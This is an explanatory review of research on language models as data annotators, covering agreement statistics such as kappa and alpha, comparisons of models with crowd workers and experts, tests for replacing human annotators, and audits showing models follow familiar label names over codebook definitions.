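# Language models as data annotators: where they fall short of human experts, and how to divide the work

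## What annotation is and how agreement is measured

Annotation, which social scientists usually call coding, means labelling texts or other material according to fixed rules. An economist may want to know which of 24,000 newspaper articles criticise a town government, or a hospital may want to know which of its records mention a side effect. An item is a single unit to be labelled, and the codebook is the written set of definitions and rules for choosing its label. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work. Some were trained experts, who know the subject and have practised applying the codebook. Others were crowd workers, whom researchers hire online and give brief instructions. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do much of it. A model annotator is a language model that receives a codebook and an item and returns a label.

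Engineers need labels to train other models. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), for instance, chose their sample sizes in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* to have enough labelled texts to train a classifier. Labels also serve as the answer key for scoring models. Social scientists mostly use labels to learn about the world, such as how often newspapers criticise mayors or whether students who set precise goals get better grades. These uses tolerate different errors. A classifier can learn well from labels with random errors, but a small error that always leans the same way can distort an estimate of how often something happens.

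### One item, from codebook to label

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) works through a task from educational research. Every week a simple scripted chatbot asks university students to set a study goal, and the researcher wants to know how specific each goal is. Two readers could interpret "specific" quite differently, so the codebook defines three scores. A goal gets 0 if it is extremely broad ("Prepare for the tutorial"), 1 if it explains some of its terms but leaves others vague, and 2 if no vague term remains unexplained. The sample answer for a 2 names the day of the tutorial and the five articles to read for it.

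The item to annotate is a conversation between the chatbot and a student who wants to catch up on geography reading. Asked for details, the student plans to read the book for last week and this week, or else to take notes from a friend's notes, and to measure progress by the number of pages written per day. The annotator has to decide whether this plan leaves some terms vague or none. The language model in the demonstration returned a 1, on the grounds that the student names the materials but sets neither an amount nor a timetable. That number goes into a spreadsheet next to the student's grade, and anyone analysing the spreadsheet can use it without reading the conversation.

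The rules matter as much as the text. Annotators using the codebook from Gilardi and colleagues decide whether a tweet is relevant to content moderation, which is how social media sites screen what their users post. A tweet by Donald Trump that Twitter has marked as "disputed" counts as irrelevant, because it is an example of moderated content and does not discuss moderation. Many sensible readers without the codebook would call it relevant. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) treats annotation as a form of measurement, with the usual tension between reliability and validity. A rule that counts keywords is reliable because it gives the same result every time, but it often misses the concept and so is not valid. A rule that relies on a reader's overall judgement stays closer to the concept but gives less repeatable results.

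Trained experts contribute knowledge that no codebook spells out in full. In *LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis* (Bermejo, Gago and colleagues, 2025), coders had to identify who was criticising Spanish town governments in news articles. Some articles give only a politician's name, so the coder has to know that person's party. Experts are slow and expensive, though, and those who have long worked together may agree because they know what the research is for, as Artstein and Poesio point out in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*. If so, a different team with the same codebook could not reproduce their labels.

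Crowd workers are numerous and label data quickly. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, bought 7,000 ratings of the emotions in news headlines for two dollars. Workers vary widely in care and skill, so researchers usually collect several labels per item and take the average or the majority.

Given the codebook and an item, a model annotator computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and produces a likely continuation as the label. Fang and colleagues warn that the most likely continuation is not necessarily the correct label. However, the model has been trained on an enormous amount of text, costs very little per item and does not tire.

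### How experts make a reference label

To score an annotator, researchers compare its answers with a reference label, which many papers call the gold label or ground truth. Bermejo and colleagues created reference labels for five questions about each of 210 Spanish news articles. They first agreed on what would count as a correct answer to each question. One author then read all the articles and answered every question. A second reader, either another author or a trained research assistant, read each article in full and answered the same questions, with the harder articles going to the authors. Where the two sets of answers differed, further authors read the article and debated the answer until they reached a consensus.

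Before those discussions, the two codings matched exactly on 82% to 91% of articles, depending on the question. They matched on 73% for the question of who was criticising whom, counting only articles that contained criticism. After the discussions, every article had one final answer to each question, so anyone who later scores a model against the final labels can't tell from them where the two readers first disagreed.

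Consensus is a reasonable way to arrive at a good label, but it cannot show that the codebook works. Artstein and Poesio, following the content analyst Klaus Krippendorff, insist that agreement counts only if coders work separately, from instructions fixed in advance. Once coders consult one another, their agreement is no longer evidence that strangers could repeat the result. Agreement therefore has to be calculated from the labels as they stood before discussion. Even those labels may not be independent. In the Spanish study, the second reader received the first reader's answers along with the article, so the 82% to 91% agreement may be somewhat inflated.

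Reference labels can also be wrong. Snow and colleagues asked crowd workers which sense of "president" a passage used: the head of a company, the head of a country other than the United States, or the US president. Ten workers labelled each of 177 passages, and the majority vote differed from the expert reference label only once. In that passage, about the Egyptian president planning a visit to Libya, the reference label classed him as the head of a company, while nine of the ten workers chose a different sense.

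According to Nakamura and colleagues, a model's label can differ from the reference label because the model is wrong, because the reference is wrong, or because the text and the codebook allow more than one defensible answer. An accuracy score does not distinguish between these explanations. Agreement between experts does not show which explanation is correct either, since, as Artstein and Poesio note, two witnesses may share the same prejudice and both be mistaken.

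### Accuracy, kappa and the rest

Suppose two annotators read the same 100 texts and mark each as positive or negative, where "positive" means that the text has the feature the researcher is looking for. Each marks 10 texts as positive, but only 5 of these are the same. They agree on 5 positives and 85 negatives, so their agreement is 90 per cent, even though they share only half of their positives.

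Some of this agreement could be luck. If each annotator labeled a random 10% of the texts positive, both would say "positive" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of texts and "negative" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. They actually agreed on 90%, which is 8 of the 18 percentage points possible above chance, and 8/18 is about 0.44. This figure is Cohen's kappa, the best-known measure of chance-corrected agreement.

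The table gives the standard measures for the example, with the second annotator's labels as the reference. TP (true positives) are texts that both annotators mark as positive, and TN (true negatives) are texts that both mark as negative. FP (false positives) are texts that only the first annotator marks as positive, and FN (false negatives) are texts that only the second marks as positive. Aₒ and Aₑ stand for observed and expected agreement, and Dₒ and Dₑ for observed and expected disagreement.

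| Measure | Formula | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all items | Share of labels that match the reference | 0.90 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of the annotator's positives that are right | 0.50 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of the true positives that the annotator finds | 0.50 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | Harmonic mean of precision and recall, low if either is low | 0.50 |
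| Cohen's kappa | (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ) | Share of the possible agreement beyond chance that two annotators reach | 0.44 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ | One minus the ratio of actual to chance disagreement | 0.45 |

Accuracy alone is a poor guide when one label is rare. An annotator who marks all 100 texts as negative without reading them also scores 90%, but with zero recall and zero kappa. Artstein and Poesio show that for a rare label, kappa is close to the share of one annotator's uses of that label that the other annotator matches. For the first annotator, that share is 5 out of 10.

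This happened when Nakamura and colleagues had three people relabel samples of 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. In four of the studies, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, and raw agreement was above 85% while alpha was below 0.45. In one of the four, where the label was "commercial issues", the coders agreed 90% of the time and alpha was 0.37. With so few positives in a sample of 100, changing a single label can change alpha a lot, so a low alpha from a small sample also needs some caution.

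*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) sets out how to compute alpha, which differs from kappa in how it estimates chance agreement. Kappa uses each annotator's own label frequencies, while alpha pools everyone's labels. In practice the two values are usually close. Alpha's larger advantage is that it works with any number of annotators, handles missing labels, and can treat small disagreements as less serious than large ones.

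The study goals make a good example of this last feature, because their scores are ordered. Fang and colleagues compared a model's scores with an expert's on ten conversations, using a first, bare prompt that gave the model the 0-to-2 scale without the definitions of the scores. Model and expert matched on three conversations and differed by one point on the other seven. If disagreement is the squared difference between two scores, the observed average is 7/10, or 0.7. The twenty scores together contain two 0s, nine 1s and nine 2s, and two scores drawn at random from that pool differ by 0.9 on average, again squared. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.7/0.9, or 0.22. (With a much fuller prompt they eventually reached 0.89.)

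Content analysts and computational linguists generally ask for an agreement coefficient of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.8. Krippendorff himself came to regard 0.8 as a low standard. Many medical researchers use a more lenient scale, on which the example's 0.44 counts as "moderate". Artstein and Poesio call the choice of threshold "little more than a black art", and it does depend on what the labels are for.

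### From crowd workers to ChatGPT

Modern cheap annotation began with studies like that of Snow and colleagues, who in 2008 posted five language tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. In the task of rating emotions, a single expert's scores correlated with those of other experts at 0.58 on average, and a single crowd worker's at only 0.43. The average of about four workers did as well as one expert, though for ratings of fear even ten workers were not enough. Such results led to a division of labour in which a few trained people labelled a small reference set and a crowd labelled most of the data. In 2023, Gilardi and colleagues gave ChatGPT 6,183 tweets and news articles to label, along with the codebooks they had written for their research assistants. ChatGPT was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than Mechanical Turk workers, and each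 label cost a third of a cent, roughly a thirtieth of the price of a worker's label.

That result cannot show that ChatGPT equals or surpasses trained political science students, because the students' own labels were the reference it was scored against. Gilardi and colleagues also measured accuracy only on texts where both students had chosen the same label. The students agreed on 79% of texts on average, so this removed about a fifth of them, presumably including many of the hardest. On the remaining texts, ChatGPT's accuracy in judging relevance ranged from 59% to 83% across the four sets of texts.

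The agreement figures in the same study also need care. Pairs of crowd workers gave the same label 56% of the time, while two runs of ChatGPT matched 91% of the time, or 97% with a setting that makes its output less random. But two runs of one model are more like one person answering twice than two people answering separately. If the model misapplies a rule in one run, it will probably do the same in the other, and the two runs will still agree.

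Bermejo and colleagues compared four models with students from a leading Spanish university, a tougher comparison than anonymous crowd workers. All four models did better than the students on all five questions. But the students were mostly undergraduates, about 19 years old, who each read three articles for course credit and had no chance to practise. The experts who made the reference labels still agreed with one another somewhat more often than the best models agreed with those labels.

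Crowd workers set a much lower standard than experts in a small comparison by Nakamura and colleagues, who recruited five specialists with doctorates for two of their labelling tasks. On the clearest texts, which they chose because different language models gave them the same label, specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time. Crowd workers agreed with specialists only 68% of the time, and with one another 60%. A model that scored between 68% and 93% would therefore beat the crowd but trail the experts. The models scored about 90% on these easy texts. Nakamura and colleagues also conclude more broadly that recent models agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. The people in that comparison were the paper's three authors, doctoral students who had no training or trial round with the codebooks and never discussed difficult cases. They note that a trained team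 would probably have agreed more.

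## How far language models fall behind trained experts

The gap between a model and trained experts is the percentage of an expert's labels that match the reference labels minus the percentage of the model's labels that do, with both measured on the same items. In the comparison by Nakamura and colleagues, for instance, the gap was around three percentage points on the clearest texts.

Many papers give only the model's score, but readers need a human score as well to tell how large the gap is. A model that matches the reference on 73% of items would be roughly level with an expert reader at identifying who was criticising whom in the Spanish news articles. The same score would be far behind human performance on a well-known set of small photographs, where an average person matches the official label 94% of the time, as Omar, Dror and colleagues report in *AltRA-Test* (2026).

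An expert who is compared with a model should not have helped make the reference labels, because helping inflates the expert's score. Suppose three people answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, and the majority answer to each becomes the reference. Each person will match the reference on 75% of items, because a person is outvoted only when both of the others give the opposite answer. A model that also tosses a coin will match it on 50%. The people appear to lead by 25 points, although they have no more skill than the model. To avoid this, researchers can score each expert only against the other experts, or bring in a new expert who did not help make the reference.

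### Finance, law and biomedicine

Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, tested models on labelling that normally requires professional knowledge. They drew 200 items from each of five existing datasets with detailed codebooks and expert labels. Every model received the codebook and an instruction to label as an expert in the field. They tested four ordinary chat models (Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) and two reasoning models (o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), which produce a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer.

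The table gives accuracy in per cent. The column for ordinary models shows whichever of the four did best on that dataset.

| Dataset | What the annotator decides | Number of labels | Best ordinary model | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFinD | How two names in a financial document are related | 22 | 67.5 | 71.5 | 73.0 |
| FOMC | Whether a sentence points to looser or tighter monetary policy, or neither | 3 | 71.5 | 73.0 | 74.0 |
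| CUAD | The type of a contract clause | 32 | 86.5 | 87.0 | 86.5 |
| FoDS | The function of a paragraph in a legal decision | 7 | 47.0 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| CODA-19 | The role of a passage in a COVID-19 abstract | 5 | 79.5 | 82.0 | 84.5 |

Averaged over the five datasets, the ordinary models scored between 64.2% and 68.7%. Scores varied far more between datasets than between models. The number of labels explains little of the variation between datasets, since the models did best at sorting contract clauses into 32 types and worst at sorting legal paragraphs into seven functions.

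Extra computation barely helped the ordinary models. Asking them to think step by step lowered each of the four models' average accuracy by 0.4 to 1.7 points. Tseng and colleagues also tried two other methods on Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Taking the majority of five separately sampled answers raised their averages by 0.2 and 0.7 points, respectively, while having each model review and revise its own answer lowered them by 0.3 and 1.4 points.

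The reasoning models did somewhat better, averaging about 72% and 73%, but most of their leads over the best ordinary model were not statistically significant. The only exceptions were Claude 3.7 Sonnet's leads on REFinD and CODA-19 over ordinary models that had reasoned step by step. However, 200 items are too few to detect modest improvements reliably. On CODA-19, even Claude 3.7 Sonnet's five-point lead over the best ordinary model that answered directly was not significant.

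Tseng and colleagues conclude that the models fall short of human experts, but they did not score any expert on these items. They decided against recruiting new annotators because the original ones were highly qualified and the comparison might have been unfair. That concern is reasonable, but without an expert's score, the size of the gap is unknown. Treating the full difference between 69% and 100% as the gap assumes that an individual expert would match the final labels every time.

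The group made the same assumption in an earlier paper, *Are Expert-Level Language Models Expert-Level Annotators?* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which reported a larger gap, with models "around 35%" behind human experts. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus on six datasets, and the models' average accuracy ranged from 56.7% to 67.8%. The reported shortfall of 32.2% to 43.3% is 100 minus those averages. The figure is now mainly of historical interest because the models are old and no expert took the test.

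All six models in the 2025 study scored between 43% and 47% on the legal paragraphs when they answered without extra prompting methods. They may share a weakness in legal reading, but they would also score badly if the lawyers who made the reference labels relied on a convention that the codebook doesn't explain. Having a new lawyer label the paragraphs with the same codebook would help to distinguish these possibilities.

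### What happens when models discuss their labels

Human annotators often settle disagreements by discussing them, and Tseng and colleagues built a version of this procedure for models. Three models first label an item separately and write down their reasons. If the labels differ, each model receives all three labels and the reasons for them, then labels the item again. After at most two of these rounds, the majority label becomes the final one.

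The models' accuracy rose over the rounds, and discussion produced more accurate labels than a majority vote on their first labels. Agreement among the models rose much more than accuracy, and became nearly perfect on all five datasets. After the second round, the models still disagreed on fewer than ten items.

Tseng and colleagues also estimated the best accuracy that a discussion could reach, assuming that it can end with the right label only if at least one model starts with that label. Suppose the reference label for a sentence about interest rates is "hawkish", meaning that the sentence points to tighter policy. If the models start with "hawkish", "neutral" and "neutral", a perfect discussion would end with "hawkish". The actual discussions were generally less accurate than this estimate, so they sometimes ended with a wrong label even though at least one model had started with the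 right one.

The models' revisions may explain this result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its first label, whether it was right or wrong. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs more often, but did not reliably drop the wrong labels and keep the right ones. A model that rarely changes its label can therefore lead the others to adopt its mistake if its explanation is plausible. In the group's 2024 experiments, a similar discussion among three models beat the average single model but not GPT-4o alone.

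Near-perfect agreement after a discussion is therefore poor evidence that the labels are right. Artstein and Poesio's rule that coders must work separately applies equally to models.

### Studies that put people beside the models

Translation offers a more direct comparison, because researchers can collect several people's judgements of the same translation. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) had annotators check translated web pages in 70 language pairs. The annotators marked the exact words that were wrong, gave each error a category such as "mistranslation" or "punctuation", and rated it major or minor. A formula then turned the errors into a score, counting a major error five times as much as most minor ones. Two people judged each translation, so the researchers could compare agreement between people with agreement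 between people and models.

Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with people significantly better than people agreed with each other on 25 of the 70 language pairs, and significantly worse on 7. GPT-OSS-120B did better on 25 pairs and worse on 11, Qwen3.5-397B better on 10 and worse on 18, and DeepSeek-V3.1 better on only 3 and worse on 55. For each model, there was no clear difference on the remaining pairs.

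Gemini exceeded the agreement between people on 25 of the 70 language pairs, but 20 of those 25 did not include English, and people agreed with each other especially poorly on such pairs. On nearly all 70 pairs, agreement between people was below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. When two people's scores are that inconsistent, a model can exceed their agreement and still produce untrustworthy scores.

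Almaghout and colleagues also examined public data from a simpler scheme, in which the annotator marks errors and then scores the translation from 0 to 100. People usually agreed better than the models here. Across 44 combinations of language pair and text type, Gemini was significantly ahead in 8 and behind in 20. The other three models were behind in 23 to 32 and ahead in at most 6.

In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) study TED talks using labels from students and one senior linguist. The annotators decided whether a sentence evaluates something and, if so, whether it expresses an emotion (Affect), assesses a person's behaviour (Judgement) or assesses a thing (Appreciation). Twenty-four students practised the scheme over a semester. The senior linguist provided labels for 440 sentences, which served as the reference for three models,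 Qwen3-30B, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral Large.

The models agreed with the linguist more closely than the students did on all three types of evaluation. For Judgement, the hardest type, the models' alpha with the linguist was between 0.23 and 0.33, compared with 0.16 for the students. For Affect, it was between 0.37 and 0.47, compared with 0.25. The comparison somewhat favours the models. The students' figure measures agreement among two students and the linguist together, so it drops whenever the two students disagree. Each model's figure involves only that model and the linguist.

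This study also cannot measure the gap between models and experts, because it has only one expert. If another senior linguist reached an alpha of 0.8 with the first, the models would be far behind, but if the two reached only 0.4, the models would be close to expert level on Affect.

The strongest result for models also comes from linguistics. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, asked people and models what "they" refers to in Reddit comments. The word can refer to several people, nobody in particular (as in "any expert worth their salt") or one specific person (as in "our lawyer and their trainees"). The 73 human participants were local students and crowd workers, some of whom said they had expertise in English. They labelled 48 comments each, while more than 40 combinations of model and prompt labelled all 174.

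The best model, Kimi K3 with web search, was right on 94.5% of comments. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 93.6%, one version of GPT-5 93.1% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 91.7%. A majority vote among the students and the self-described experts reached 86.2%. The local students averaged 80.8%. Crowd workers who described themselves as experts scored just under 70%, no better than those who didn't.

One student scored 95.7%, higher than any model. The best model scored 89.9% on the same comments, so an easy set does not explain the result. Still, the difference is about three comments, and the top scorer among 73 people on fewer than 50 comments probably had some luck.

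Hartmann made the reference labels, and a colleague with expertise in linguistics labelled comments separately as a check. Their agreement gives a better idea of expert performance. They reached a kappa of 0.83, which corresponds to matching labels on about 89% of comments if the three meanings are equally common (one third by chance, plus 0.83 of the remaining two thirds). Kimi K3 matched Hartmann's labels more often than that, so there is no sign that it falls behind experts on this task, though this does not prove that it understands pronouns better than linguists do. Hartmann had removed the fully ambiguous comments beforehand, so the result applies only to comments with a clear answer.

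The models in these studies range from mid-sized open models to Kimi K3 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. None of the studies includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may well be closer to expert performance.

### Which tasks have large gaps

Models can fail at tasks that people find easy. The clearest failure in the translation study involved translations into Egyptian Arabic, about 60% of which were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. Both people and models had instructions to give zero to any translation in the wrong variety of a language. People did so, and their agreement was above 0.90. The models gave these translations high scores, presumably because the meaning was accurate. Their agreement with people was negative, which is worse than chance.

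Omar and colleagues found something similar when they measured how agreement among three people changes if a model replaces one of them. On the Loneliness dataset, agreement fell from 0.90 among people to 0.61 with the best model. On restaurant reviews, where annotators judge whether a customer liked the food or the service, agreement was at least as high with any of the models as among people alone. Low human agreement is therefore a poor guide to where models will fall behind. The largest measured gaps occur where people consistently apply a rule or background knowledge and models do not.

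Language models are also worse than people at finding the words that contain errors. On an older set of translations, two people's marked errors overlapped with an F1 of 0.51, while the models' overlap with people was between 0.39 and 0.44. The gap grows when the errors are small or rare. The best models nearly matched the human figure for major errors (0.43 against 0.45), but they reached at most 0.17 against 0.33 for minor errors and 0.06 against 0.28 for punctuation errors. As translation systems improve, more of the remaining errors are minor, so a model that is good enough for ranking bad systems may be of little use for ranking better ones.

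Models also struggle when the label depends on what a word describes. In the TED talks, "weird" often expresses a judgement of a person, but in "it's been a weird 100 years" it describes a period of time and should count as Appreciation. The students disagreed about this sentence too. Across all the sentences, the models found most cases of Affect but only 16% to 22% of Judgement cases.

The gap also depends on how often each kind of item occurs. Hartmann chose roughly equal numbers of the three uses of "they", but in ordinary text the plural is by far the most common, and Kimi K3 labelled every plural correctly. When the results are reweighted to natural frequencies, its accuracy rises to 98.6%, compared with 92.3% for the better half of the human annotators. Its errors are on the rarer uses, which are often the ones a linguist wants to study, and an average over a natural sample can easily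 hide these errors.

### The alternative annotator test

Researchers often lack a trustworthy reference label and simply want to know whether a model could take the place of one of their annotators. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for this. At least three people label the same sample of items, and so does the model. The test then goes as follows:

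1. Leave one person out. For each item, calculate what share of the other people chose the same label as that person, and what share chose the same label as the model.
2. Count the items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and those on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties go into both counts.
3. Subtract an allowance from the person's count, because human labels cost more. Use a statistical test to check whether the model still comes out ahead. If it does, it wins against that person.
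4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose three experts label 100 paragraphs. On one paragraph, the first expert chooses "facts", while the other two and the model choose "ruling". If we leave out the first expert, the model matches both remaining experts and the first expert matches neither, so the model is ahead on this paragraph. If we leave out the second expert instead, the model and the second expert each match one of the remaining two, so they tie.

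Now suppose that over all 100 paragraphs the model is closer to the other two experts on 10, the first expert is closer on 16, and they tie on 74. The model does at least as well on 84% of paragraphs and the expert on 90%. The difference, *d*, is 0.06 in the expert's favour. The test statistic is

*t* = (*d* − ε) / (*s* / √*n*)

where ε is the allowance, *s* is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences (here about 0.51) and *n* is the number of items. A clearly negative *t* is a win for the model. With an allowance of 0.2, *t* is about −2.8, so the model wins, even though the expert was closer more often. With an allowance of 0.1, *t* is only about −0.8 and the model does not win. It needs to win against two of the three experts to pass.

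Whether a model passes depends heavily on the allowance. As a rule of thumb, Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained workers or students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. The allowance is largest for experts because they are the most expensive, so the model faces the most lenient test against the best annotators. When Calderon and colleagues varied the allowance, four models failed on almost every dataset if it was below 0.05 and passed on almost every dataset if it was above 0.3. Since a pass partly reflects what annotators cost, the two percentages before the allowance, 84% and 90% in the example, are a better measure of the gap.

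Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 items, but with the smaller allowance of 0.1, a model typically needed 100 to 150 to pass. They applied the test to six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. With plain prompts, at least one model passed on each of the seven datasets that crowd workers or other non-experts labelled. Models passed on only one of the three datasets that experts labelled, even with the larger allowance. Adding four worked examples to the prompt let two models pass on a second.

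A model can also pass overall but fail on parts of a task. When describing photographs of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on features of colour, such as the number of colours in a lesion, but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A dermatologist would need all of these features, so each should have its own test.

### When people disagree or label only a few items

The alternative annotator test works badly when the human annotators often disagree. If the remaining annotators contradict one another, luck largely determines whether the model or the excluded person matches them more often. The differences become noisy, so even a good model will probably fail. Calderon and colleagues see some benefit in this, since a failure can alert researchers to unclear rules or unsuitable annotators. But a failure may also have little to do with the model.

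The test also needs many labels from each person. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people each rated only ten pairs, too few to compare the model reliably with each person, so the share of wins was uninformative. The newer test by Omar and colleagues avoids this problem by treating the annotators as a pool. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's label and measures how much agreement changes. By default, the model passes if disagreement grows by less than 10%, with allowance for sampling error. If human agreement is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so agreement may fall to about 0.56.

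Low human agreement causes the opposite error. The more the human annotators disagree, the more extra disagreement the test allows. In simulations, a model that labelled at random could pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore advise against using the test if agreement is below 0.2.

They applied it to 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Even with the best of several prompting methods for each model, only 95 of 201 model-dataset pairs passed. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets, while two versions of GPT-5.6 passed on 8 and 9 of 17. No model passed on four of the datasets, including Loneliness and a set of image captions rated by experts.

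Omar and colleagues could check the verdicts on the small photographs, which have official labels. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as an average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is encouraging, but people rarely share a misunderstanding of a photograph. If annotators and the model misread a codebook in the same way, neither test can detect it.

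A model that passes is about as useful as one more person from the same group. If the group is made up of crowd workers, the model may still be far behind experts, and even a model that matches a single expert may do worse than a panel of three. When only one expert is available, Calderon and colleagues suggest treating that expert's labels as the reference and testing whether the model matches them better than non-experts do. This comparison can justify using a model instead of students, but measuring the gap to experts requires at least a second expert.

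## Following the label name instead of the written definition

A model can closely match expert labels without using the codebook. Category names such as "protest" and "riot" are ordinary words that appear many times in a model's training data, so the name alone is often enough to pick the right label. Codebook adherence is the extent to which an annotator's labels follow from the written definitions. Accuracy differs from adherence only on items where the definition and the name's everyday meaning lead to different labels, and a typical sample may contain few of these.

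Researchers define even familiar words in quite different ways. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, compared the definitions of "protest" in four established codebooks. One requires at least three participants and excludes labour strikes, hunger strikes and anything online. Another counts both kinds of strike as protest, but codes a demonstration in favour of a policy as "diplomatic cooperation".

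Suppose a researcher wants to know how often residents protest in public against their town council. Her codebook defines a protest as ten or more people gathering in a public place to oppose a council decision. Out of 100 news articles, 40 describe a protest in the everyday sense, but only 34 of those meet her definition. The other six are about a lone hunger striker, an online campaign, a rally in support of the mayor and three strikes at private firms. A model that uses the everyday meaning instead of her definition and labels all 40 articles as protests is 94% accurate, but it mislabels all six articles that her definition excludes and overstates the number of protests by 18%. If online campaigns become more common the next year, the model's labels will show a rise in protests even if the number of street protests stays the same.

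### An audit with reassigned definitions

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, designed an audit in which the name and the definition conflict on every item. It works as follows:

1. Start with a codebook in which every label name has an entry, consisting of a definition and any clarifications and examples.
2. Move each entry to a different label name without changing its wording.
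3. Give the model the altered codebook and a text that people labelled under the original one.
4. Check whether the model's label follows the moved definition, keeps the original mapping or does neither.

For example, the name "assassination" might now appear with the definition of a riot, a violent clash between two sizeable groups. For a news report about two student groups fighting, the label "assassination" follows the written definition, "riot" follows the original pairing of name and definition, and "terrorism" follows neither.

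Mishra and colleagues tested Mistral-7B, a small open model with seven billion parameters, on ten such rearrangements, using 1,000 texts from each of three datasets. The table shows the average percentage of labels in each group.

| Texts | Labels in the codebook | Followed the definition | Kept the original mapping | Other label | Invalid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protest reports | 8 | 10.8 | 55.8 | 32.4 | 1.1 |
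| Reports of political violence in Pakistan | 12 | 12.9 | 20.9 | 65.3 | 0.9 |
| Sentences from party manifestos | 49 | 3.2 | 30.3 | 57.9 | 8.6 |

A model that picked one of the eight protest labels at random would follow the moved definition 12.5% of the time, so Mistral's 10.8% is no better than chance. For the other two datasets, chance would give about 8% and 2%, and Mistral did only slightly better. But on the reports from Pakistan, nearly two thirds of its labels matched neither mapping. The altered codebook seems to have disrupted its labeling there, which is a different failure from following familiar label names.

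A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, labelled 200 texts from each dataset under one rearrangement. It followed the definition on 24.5% of the protest reports, 24.5% of the violence reports and none of the manifesto sentences. It kept the original mapping on 45% to 57% of texts, depending on the dataset.

### What fine-tuning and examples change

Researchers often fine-tune a model that labels poorly by training it further on labelled texts from the task. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B separately on each dataset and repeated the audit. With the original codebook, F1 improved in all six cases. With the altered codebooks, the share of labels that kept the original mapping also rose in all six, by 5 to 29 percentage points. Both models followed the moved definitions less often on the protest reports. Llama followed them more often on the manifestos, by two points, and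 the other three cases showed no reliable change.

This is unsurprising, because every label name in the fine-tuning data has its usual meaning. A model can therefore improve its score by learning which texts go with which name, without learning to follow the definitions more closely.

Another common way to raise accuracy is to add labelled examples to the prompt. For each item, Mishra and colleagues retrieved the 8 to 20 most similar training texts and included them with their human labels. This raised Mistral's F1 from 0.55 to 0.77 on the violence reports and from 0.40 to 0.55 on the manifestos. But giving each item the most common label among its retrieved texts, without using a language model, achieved 93% of the gain on the violence reports and 75% on the manifestos.

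The labels on these examples strongly affect which mapping a model follows. In one experiment on the violence reports, the researchers swapped the definitions of "assassination" and "terrorism" but left the old labels on the examples. Mistral's F1, measured against the swapped definitions, was 0.37. When they relabelled the same examples to match the new definitions, it rose to 0.74. Llama-3.3-70B's F1 rose from 0.39 to 0.79. These higher scores don't show that the models read the definitions, because a model could get them largely by copying the examples' labels.

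Written guidance still has some influence. On the manifestos, swapping the labels only in the examples led Llama-3.3-70B to change 71% of the affected labels when the prompt contained just the examples, but 9% when it also contained the original codebook. On the violence reports, the codebook reduced the changes from 89% to 79%. Some of the reduction may come from the list of label names that the codebook adds to the prompt. A team that revises a definition should also relabel its stored examples, since the model may otherwise keep applying the old rule.

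### Other tests of codebook adherence

Two years before this audit, Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, proposed seven tests for political science codebooks. The first four need no human labels:

- Does the model return only labels that the codebook allows?
- Can it name the label for a definition copied word for word from the codebook?
- Can it do the same for the codebook's own examples?
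- Do its labels stay the same when the entries appear in a different order?

The other three tests use texts with reference labels. One replaces the label names with placeholders such as LABEL_1, and another swaps the names. The third adds an arbitrary rule to the codebook that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and adds a sentence about elephants to the document. The model should drop the label only when both the rule and the sentence are present. It passes if it answers correctly in all four combinations of with and without the rule and with and without the sentence.

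Halterman and Keith ran the first four tests on four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Three of the models were good at matching copied definitions and examples to their labels, but all four changed some labels when the order changed. Halterman and Keith ran the remaining tests on two of the models. Both did poorly on the elephant rule and lost accuracy when label names were replaced with placeholders or swapped. Finding a definition in a long prompt is evidently easier for these models than applying it.

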